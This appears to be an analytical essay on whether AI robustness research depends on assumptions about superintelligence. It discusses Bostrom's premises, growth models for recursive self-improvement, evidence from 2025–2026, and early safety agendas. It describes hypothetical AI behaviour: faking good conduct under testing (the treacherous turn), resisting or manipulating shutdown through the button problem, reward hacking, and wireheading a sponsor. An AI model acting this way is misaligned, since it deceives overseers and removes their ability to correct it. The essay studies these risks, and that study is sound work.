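# Does AI robustness research depend on assumptions about superintelligence?

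## Bostrom's argument and what it means for research to depend on it

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. One of its technical branches, robustness research, studies why AI systems fail on unusual, altered or deliberately hostile inputs, and how to make them fail less often. Image classifiers, driverless cars and chatbots all fail in this way, so the work has uses today. But many people in AI safety also worry that someone may eventually build a machine far more capable than any human, and that people might then lose control of it.

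The most influential statement of that concern is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. It compares humanity's position beside a superintelligent machine to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on human actions than on their own. Critics answer that AI safety research takes such a machine for granted although nobody has shown how to build one, and that the failures of existing systems matter more. To judge that criticism, one needs to know what Bostrom argued and what it would mean for a piece of research to depend on his argument.

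### The premises

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the earlier *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it is good at only one thing. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community because they aren't integrated enough to count as a single intellect. A system could therefore do a great deal of damage while falling far short of superintelligence.

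The first premise is that superintelligence is possible. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, reconstructs two reasons for it. First, there are several separate technical routes, so the failure of one would not show that superintelligence is impossible. Second, AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would build better ones in turn, a process called recursive self-improvement. The conclusion is only that superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility. As Robert Hart points out in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Bostrom says in his preface that he is not claiming that a breakthrough is close or that anyone can predict its date. Whether anyone can build such a system at all is a separate dispute. The other premises concern what would follow if somebody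 did.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A philosopher might object that a fully rational being would see that counting grains of sand forever is pointless. Bostrom can grant this, because a being can be intelligent in his sense without being fully rational. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan the rest of his week brilliantly. The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid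 would not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a sceptical look back at the book, makes the claim much stronger by glossing "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them. The thesis means we can't assume that a clever enough machine would be good because it was clever, but to conclude that it would be dangerous, we also need a reason to expect its builders to get its goals wrong. Bostrom's reason is that it is probably technically easier to build a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal is to promote human welfare. This is a conjecture about engineering, and people can gather some evidence for or against it without having a superintelligence.

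The third part of Bostrom's argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. We can therefore predict these intermediate goals without knowing the final one. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, getting better technology and acquiring resources. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by staying in operation. This gives it a reason to survive, even if its designers gave its survival no value. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Bostrom observes in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* that a superintelligent agent could foresee attempts to switch it off and take precautions against them.

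None of this requires fear of death or a lust for power. Bostrom dislikes Stephen Omohundro's earlier term, "basic drives", because it suggests such motives. People can pursue a goal without having a drive to do so, as most do when they file their tax returns.

The thesis also applies more strongly to some agents than to others. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice such reasons. He adds that an agent without an efficient way to turn raw matter into something useful may find that hoarding resources isn't worth the effort, and that rivals with similar powers complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands. His case for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with no serious competitors and weaker for more ordinary agents, which matters when applying the thesis to present systems.

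The fourth premise is that the first superintelligence might have no serious competitors. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group run by Katja Grace (2014) discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, since it might be enough to outmatch the world's armies or steal what others produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive lead, especially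 if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The argument therefore depends a good deal on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom thought in 2003 that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If it takes decades, and many firms and governments move at about the same pace, the fourth premise looks much weaker, but the second and third are unaffected.

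The last premise concerns testing, and it bears most directly on robustness research. Bostrom (2014) illustrates it with a story in the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgment by the software, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a group of researchers builds a general system and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. It behaves well, and better the smarter it gets, so they make the mistake of letting it out. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He calls this change the treacherous turn, and it happens because cooperation is the system's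 best way to get what it is after only until it becomes strong enough.

Bayes' rule makes the point about testing exact. Let U be the hypothesis that a system's goals conflict with human interests, and let G be good behaviour in the tests. Then

odds of U after the tests = odds of U before the tests × P(G | U) / P(G | not U).

If a weak system has bad goals, they will probably show up in a test. P(G | U) is therefore low, the fraction is well below one, and a clean test is evidence against bad goals. But if the system can tell when it is being tested, and passing helps it, it will behave well whatever its goals are. Both probabilities are then close to one, so the fraction is too, and the test barely changes the odds.

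If good behaviour can't count against the worry, a critic may fairly ask what could. One possible answer is evidence from inside the system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that many researchers doubt whether behaviour alone will give enough assurance about more agentic models, and that interpretability research tries to provide more by examining a model's intermediate computations. If it succeeds, the worry becomes testable again. The treacherous turn is a claim about the limits of behavioural evidence, and it applies only to a system with the ability and the incentive to fake good behaviour.

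### How the premises combine

The usual illustration of Bostrom's argument involves paperclips. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom meant it to stop people from picturing superintelligent machines as particularly clever maths nerds.

Suppose someone builds a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Orthogonality implies that its intelligence gives it no reason to reject the goal. Instrumental convergence implies that it has reason to collect metal, energy and computing power, and to deal with anyone who might turn it off. Humans might do that, and they are also made of matter it could use. If it has a decisive lead, nobody can stop it. Its owner had no warning, because while the system was weak, the best way to get paperclips made was to run the factory well. In Bostrom's example, the system turns first the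 Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A modest target doesn't obviously help. Bostrom notes that a system told to make just 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so didn't require giving up anything it valued.

The outcome changes if any link fails. A system with equally powerful rivals may have to bargain. If its capabilities grow slowly, its owner may notice odd behavior while he can still shut it down. The links also differ in how much they depend on superintelligence. Orthogonality applies to more or less any level of intelligence, and convergence applies by degrees. The treacherous turn requires a system that can model its overseers and plan around them, which might fall well short of superintelligence. Only the decisive lead, and with it the step from a bad accident to the end of human control, requires something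 close to superintelligence in the full sense. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive can therefore reject Bostrom's conclusion and still find about half of his premises useful.

### Robustness, alignment and "near-term" risk

Robustness is the property of working as intended on unusual, changed or deliberately hostile inputs, so a claim that a system is robust means little unless it specifies which inputs. Systems can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data they learned from and the data they meet in use, as when a vision system that learned to drive in California meets snow. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed or chosen to make a system err. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that to measure robustness against an attacker, researchers first have to write down a threat model, which specifies what the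 attacker wants, knows and can do.

Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on existential safety, uses a slightly wider definition: a system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or group, which could be all of humanity. This leaves open whose values those should be, so an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned by this definition.

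Robustness and alignment both refer to what somebody intended, so they overlap. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what the designer wanted, is a borderline case. In a neglected example from Bostrom, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more reliably. Bostrom counts this as a treacherous turn too, although the system wasn't hiding anything at first. Its behaviour changed because its objective was badly stated and it gained new options. Engineers run into milder cases of this in systems with no strategic ability, so research on either kind of case can plausibly inform the other. In the milder cases, however, people can still intervene.

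A deployment failure is a harm or malfunction that a system causes in real use. The "system" includes the model, its operators and its safeguards. For example, if a guard switches off an alarm because it rings too often and then misses a break-in, that is a deployment failure, even if the alarm's software worked perfectly. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source.

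People commonly divide the harms into near-term risk, from systems that exist or soon will, and long-term risk, from much more capable systems that may come later. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term describes how severe the harm would be and doesn't specify when it would occur, though people often use it as a synonym for "long-term".

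"Near-term" can refer to when a harm occurs, what kind of system causes it, or how certain the evidence is. Software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend can be near-term in all three senses, because courts already use it, it is a familiar kind of program, and people have measured its errors. Undark cites a case in which such software wrongly flagged Black people twice as often. The ambiguity is easy to miss in examples like this, where all three senses apply.

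A risk can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses political propaganda on social media, which already happens with existing technology. But he writes that it may harm people's autonomy "if successful", and whether it succeeds is much harder to establish than whether it happens. Personal data that a company collects today with ordinary software might hurt someone in thirty years, so the system exists now but the harm is far off. If somebody built a superintelligence three years from now, the danger would be close in time, but the system would be unlike anything people have dealt with and the evidence would still consist mostly of argument. Calling a risk "near-term" or "long-term" therefore does not establish how soon it would arise or how strong the evidence for it is.

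### The two positions

Those who agree with Bostrom think the stakes justify starting work before superintelligence exists. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that superintelligence would deserve serious thought even if it had only a small chance of arriving soon, and that the initial choice of goals is of the utmost importance because the first superintelligence might be unstoppable. The conclusion in the Karlsruhe map of Bostrom's book is that people need methods for designing a system's values, since merely trying to contain a superintelligence would be unreliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued more recently that building one would be disastrous, and a Lawfare article about their argument notes that some AI executives now explicitly plan to try.

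The critics argue that attention and money should go to systems that people already use. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher quoted in Undark, says that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering an "ultraintelligence" and calls the worry "irresponsibly distracting". The researcher Kate Crawford says the threats are here for people who already face marginalisation or bias. Loss of privacy, manipulation, opaque decisions and bias, all of which Müller discusses at length, can do harm without superintelligence.

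### Three kinds of dependence

A critic who says that a robustness project depends on superintelligence might mean that the researchers took it up because they expect superintelligence. But someone who fears an uncontrollable machine could spend five years making image classifiers harder to fool, as practice for dealing with one, and a carmaker could still use the results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that AI safety researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. They think this is unfortunate, and would themselves count any work that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research. Their finding is good evidence about researchers' motives, but not about whether the methods work.

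The critic might instead mean that the result is useful only if superintelligence arrives. For example, in 2003 Bostrom asked how a superintelligence's benevolence should be shared among different people and nonhuman creatures, and an answer would be useful only if someone built a superintelligence.

The complaint might instead be about priority, meaning that the work is the best use of money or talent only if superintelligence is likely enough. A foundation with one grant might have to choose between a method for supervising models that can answer questions their supervisors can't and an audit of biased court software. Both have some value today, but which one should get the grant may depend on how likely one thinks superintelligence is.

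A little algebra keeps these apart. Say that a project is worth *a* if superintelligence arrives and *b* if it doesn't, that a rival project is worth *c* either way, and that *p* is the probability of superintelligence. The first project is the better choice when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *c*, which for *a* > *b* means *p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With invented values of 100 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 5 for *c*, the threshold is 3/98, or about 3%. Someone who puts superintelligence at 10% should fund the first project, and someone who puts it at 1% should fund the rival. Dependence of usefulness is the special case in which *b* is zero. If *b* is at least as large as *c*, the project wins whatever one believes about superintelligence, and its priority doesn't depend on it at all. Motive does not appear in the formula anywhere. (The formula is crude. It ignores, for one thing, that the tenth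 grant on a problem usually buys less than the first. It also hides a large disagreement inside *a*, which becomes enormous if one counts future lives as Bostrom does.)

A critic can therefore be right about one kind of dependence and wrong about another. Fear of superintelligence may well have started a project that would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never came. And a defender who shows that a result is useful today hasn't yet shown that the money was well spent. The same three questions apply to every research programme, accident and argument in this dispute: did people take it up because they expect superintelligence, what would it be worth if superintelligence never came, and would it still deserve priority?

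## The objection that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence

A common complaint against Bostrom concerns *p*, the probability that superintelligence arrives at all. Nobody has built one, and nobody can say how to. Bostrom's book lists five possible routes: writing sufficiently capable software, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer (whole-brain emulation), enhancing brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and linking people and machines into networks more intelligent than any of their members. But none of these routes came with instructions, and no engineering team in 2014 could have promised to build a superintelligence by a given date.

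In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil superintelligent machines with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The serious argument behind the joke is that something can be possible but so remote that preparing for it now is a waste of effort.

*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) raises a more technical objection to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in machine intelligence through recursive self-improvement. The paper says this idea runs counter to what computer scientists understand about computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. For some problems, the best known methods need about 2ⁿ steps for an input of size *n*, so a machine twice as fast can handle an input only one unit larger in the same time. If designing minds is that kind of problem, being smarter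 than the last generation helps each new generation very little in designing the next.

Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had done formal work on the question, and complexity alone seems unlikely to settle it. Human brains face the same limits, and evolution still produced them. A machine could be far better than people at science without solving the hardest problems exactly, since people don't solve those exactly either. Dietterich and Horvitz also thought that self-design might still lead to significant jumps in competence. They asked computer scientists to keep studying loss of control even if they judged the risk to be very small and far off, though they wanted more effort on near-term problems such as bugs and cyberattacks.

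"Nobody knows how" can mean that nobody knows how to build human-level AI, which is Ng's point. It can also mean that nobody has given a good reason to expect human-level AI to turn into something vastly better. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is probably the best-known critic of the current route to human-level AI. He argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not reach it however large they become, because predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works. He may be right, but he is working on a different architecture that he hopes will do better, so his view gives little support to the claim that there is no route.

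In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes, "We have no idea how to create such machines." He doubts they are possible, and thinks that if they are, we are still many key innovations away from them. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. AI companies hope their models will work out the missing steps by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this idea a warmed-over trope from the 1960s and says it lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

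Newport is right that the companies can't list the missing steps. But the age of an idea is not evidence against it, and people can measure whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. Newport's post contains no such measurements. He also points out that some of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that predict protein structures, have little to do with language models. That supports his case against the companies, but it also means that AI as a whole wouldn't fail just because language models did.

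*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science opinion piece from the same month, argues that the best models still reason inconsistently and perform unreliably outside their training data, and that they may become too expensive to keep developing along the current path. If so, investors might give up before anyone found the missing ideas. That would delay superintelligence, perhaps by decades, but it wouldn't show that the ideas don't exist.

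### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI approaches human intelligence. But in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the further claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Bostrom's case for this rests on a simple equation:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

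Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does its own research, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence *I*. How *I* grows then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If recalcitrance rises as *I* rises, that percentage falls. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate of *I* is proportional to *I*², which is hyperbolic growth and would reach infinity in a finite time. Bostrom's model uses this last assumption, and with his numbers intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

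To argue that recalcitrance would fall, Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every eighteen months, in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) plus advances in software. In fact, the effort grew enormously. Thorstad cites an economic study that found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace by spending far more money and hiring many more people, so recalcitrance was rising. Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware capacity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases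 in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Returns on research have fallen outside the semiconductor industry too. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish near the surface get caught first. He thinks a machine would face the same difficulty as a person, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make. Research can also stall on a single bottleneck. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Physics also limits progress, since the smallest transistors are now only about ten atoms across. For these reasons, he thinks defenders of the hypothesis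 need very strong evidence and don't have it.

The philosopher David Chalmers had offered one piece of evidence, that the modest gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest and easiest days of the field, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

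Thorstad's historical point about Moore's law seriously weakens Bostrom's model. But the same history shows that growth can stay exponential for decades while ideas get harder to find, provided that research effort grows too. Chipmakers had to pay for the extra effort, whereas a self-improving AI would supply it itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that automation can offset diminishing returns in this way. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, and no company has achieved it. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), judged it "very unlikely" that the difficulty of research would block explosive economic growth. However, an economy can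 grow explosively without containing a superintelligence.

Diminishing returns also don't necessarily rule out a singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a system that improves by half as much in each generation as in the one before, so it can improve forever without getting past double its original intelligence. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the exact conditions for growth to reach infinity in a finite time: the lengths of the generations must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is finite, so a system with these gains reaches a singularity.

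It would take about a hundred years to do so, which shows that the word "singularity" implies little about dates. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't require infinity, and a process with an upper limit might reach superintelligence if the limit is high enough.

A bottleneck stops an intelligence explosion only if it doesn't shrink. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurs only if the returns to research are greater than one. Those returns depend on whichever is slower, the growth in the effective supply of computing power as technology improves or the decline in the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In Thorstad's example, a tenth of the work can't be sped up, so the overall speedup is at most tenfold. If that share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

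Physical experiments would probably remain a bottleneck for a while. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for their results. In his simulation, an agent chooses which hypotheses to test. A more intelligent agent chooses better, but each test takes just as long. The best possible agent needed about 9 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took a hundred. However, Luuk assumes that the length of a test is fixed, and a clever scientist might think of a quicker one. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. His argument is therefore more relevant to how quickly a superintelligence could invent new physical technology than to whether anyone could build a superintelligence.

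### Whether to prepare for something nobody can build

Defenders of early preparation reply that a route to superintelligence may exist even though nobody knows it yet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine in a speech in September 1933. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and by the next day had thought of the neutron chain reaction, which later made reactors and bombs possible.

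Rutherford's mistake about atomic energy is weak evidence on its own, because the same argument would support perpetual-motion machines, which nobody knows how to build and experts rightly dismiss. People tell his story because he was wrong, and there are no famous stories about the many physicists who correctly called something impossible. Superintelligence has more support than perpetual motion, however. By 1933 physicists already knew that atoms contained a huge amount of energy, but not how to release it. Human brains similarly prove that physical systems can have general intelligence, though not that anything can have far more of it than humans do. This makes superintelligence more plausible than perpetual motion, but Rutherford's mistake is no guide to how much more.

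Russell also argues that preparation may take longer than the warning allows. Suppose that finding a reliable way to control a superintelligence would take twenty years, and that the first unmistakable sign of one would come five years before it arrived. Anyone who waited for the sign would start fifteen years too late. Ng's comparison fails on this point because a settlement on Mars would fill up slowly, and its residents would notice the crowding while they could still do something about it.

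This reply could also justify almost anything, because it is easy to imagine a disaster that gives no warning. It needs a reason to expect little warning, and the usual one is that AI would improve very fast once it could improve itself. So the case for starting now depends on the growth assumptions that Thorstad disputes. If he is right, people would probably have longer to react.

The reply also depends on people being able to do useful work in advance. Thorstad points out that safety techniques for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to deep learning, and today's techniques may be just as irrelevant to whatever comes next. He adds that future generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. These are strong reasons not to design detailed controls for a machine that nobody can describe, but much weaker reasons not to study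 how learned systems fail, because researchers already have such systems to study and the results are useful now.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, some critics thought events had settled the matter. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that none of the phenomena the argument requires had appeared, naming sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and intractable lethal misalignment.

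His main evidence is weaker than he thinks. One of his graphs shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but he drew the line by applying a known scaling law to the growth in computing power, so it would have been smooth however the models had performed. Another graph compares rising research spending with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink as scores approached the maximum of 100%.

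Much of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026. In March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later its best model could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. Over this period the length of task that AI models could complete doubled about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled about every seven. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In May 2025 Anthropic's model averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 a newer model averaged about 52 times.

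Those tasks have a clear goal that somebody else has set, and Anthropic has less evidence about whether its models can choose what to work on. In one experiment, it gave a group of agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In another test, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and its best from April 2026 beat it 64% of the time.

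Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, but it acknowledges that lines of code overstate productivity, that full recursive self-improvement hasn't happened, and that the trend may stall because good research judgment might not come from more computing power and data, though it thinks a stall unlikely. Spending figures from OpenAI point in the same direction but are even harder to interpret, because they measure how much researchers use coding agents rather than how much they get out of them. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on the agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

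Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development but still expects progress to look more linear than exponential. On this view, the more computing power and agents a company puts into a problem, the more effort it loses to friction and repetition. Anthropic and its more careful critics therefore agree that AI helps to build AI but disagree about how much.

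### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put a number on this. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, without any growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing power. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

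Each quantity is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The third quantity is estimated at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle quantity must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

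Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback probably isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, this is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return may be lower.

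The margin is thin, however. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and the paper also cites a 2026 estimate that puts the improvement at tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a return of 9% is enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, the return is about 4% per point, which is too low under either estimate. But the return has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points instead of being spread over sixteen, the return would be about 19% per point. It seems that nobody outside the companies can yet say whether their return exceeds the threshold, and the companies may not know either.

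Even crossing the line wouldn't guarantee superintelligence. The acceleration could be brief, ending when researchers run short of data or of computing power for experiments. It could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at much else. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), the research organisation where two of the paper's authors work, lists several such reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. The two authors don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

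El Louadi's claim about sustained recursive self-improvement therefore still holds, at least if it means a loop that runs without people. His broader statement that humans control the process at every stage is less accurate now that agents have designed every experiment in a research project. Strategic awareness is harder to check. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and whether that shows strategic awareness depends on what they were trying to do. Lethal misalignment would result from an intelligence explosion, so it makes no sense to expect it beforehand.

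El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. This is right in principle, but how much more sceptical they should be depends on when they expected one. Suppose someone thought that, if an explosion was ever coming, there was a 10% chance it would have happened by 2025. Its absence multiplies their odds that one will ever come by only 0.9. El Louadi concedes that data through 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

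### Forecasts

Experts disagree widely about dates, partly because they are predicting different things. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. The answers changed somewhat with the wording of the question. In another survey from the same period, the median highly cited researcher gave a 50% chance by 2050.

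More recent forecasts concern the speed of progress. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark sees evidence that outsiders don't, but his company also benefits if people believe him. Even if he is right, the successor might not be much better than the system that built it.

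*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports another survey that comes closer to Thorstad's question. The median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence, so at least half of them thought an explosion on that timescale unlikely even if human-level AI arrived. But 20% is much higher than Thorstad would allow, and the paper concludes that developers should prepare for an explosion.

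### What the objection weakens

Anyone who predicts superintelligence in 2028 has to believe that a feedback loop of very uncertain strength is about to cross a threshold and stay above it. The objection is a good reason to distrust such dates, and anyone who is nearly certain that superintelligence is coming soon. To justify his confidence in the opposite direction, Newport would also need to know how strong the loop is.

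Thorstad's argument also weakens Bostrom's fourth premise, the decisive lead, because that premise depends on fast improvement. Someone who still expects an existential catastrophe has to explain how AI systems with more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and influence, could cause one. Thorstad commends recent attempts, but he thinks they have a long way to go, because a financial disaster or a misfired weapon is very far from the end of humanity.

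The objection changes a funding decision only if it moves the funder's estimate across the threshold for funding the work. In the earlier example, where the threshold was about 3%, a funder whose estimate fell from 10% to 5% after reading Thorstad would make the same decision as before, while one whose estimate fell to 1% would change it. The objection doesn't affect the value of work that is useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

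The objection also doesn't apply to dangers that don't require superintelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined an autonomous system with access to large weapons systems, major financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules. They noted that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks."

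## Research agendas written with and without superintelligence in mind

AI safety researchers have to decide what kind of system to plan for. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), planned for a superintelligence in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which came out a few months after Bostrom's book. Eighteen months later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used a robot that cleans offices as its running example.

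Both groups describe an experiment in which two researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to make a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The algorithm produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as a weak early example of the plans a superintelligence might find, while Amodei and colleagues treat it as a case of reward hacking that had already happened.

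### A shutdown button and a smarter successor

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to get the agent to cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. They called the last of these "corrigibility". People correct today's software by switching it off and editing the code. A superintelligent system might move to other hardware or build other agents before anyone switched it off, and if Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, it would usually have a reason to.

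The simplest version of the problem involves a shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps working and 0 if someone presses the button. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the programmers try to fix this by awarding 20 units for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten somebody into pressing it. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, is to add a payment *C* for shutting down, chosen so that

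expected utility if switched off + *C* = expected utility if left on.

Here *C* is 10, and the agent gains nothing by protecting the button or by pressing it. It also gains nothing by keeping the button in working order, so it will cut the wire to the button if the wire gets in the way of its work. Soares and Fallenstein considered utility indifference only a partial solution. They didn't think a simple penalty for deception would work either, because the agent would have a reason to find forms of manipulation that the programmers' definition didn't cover.

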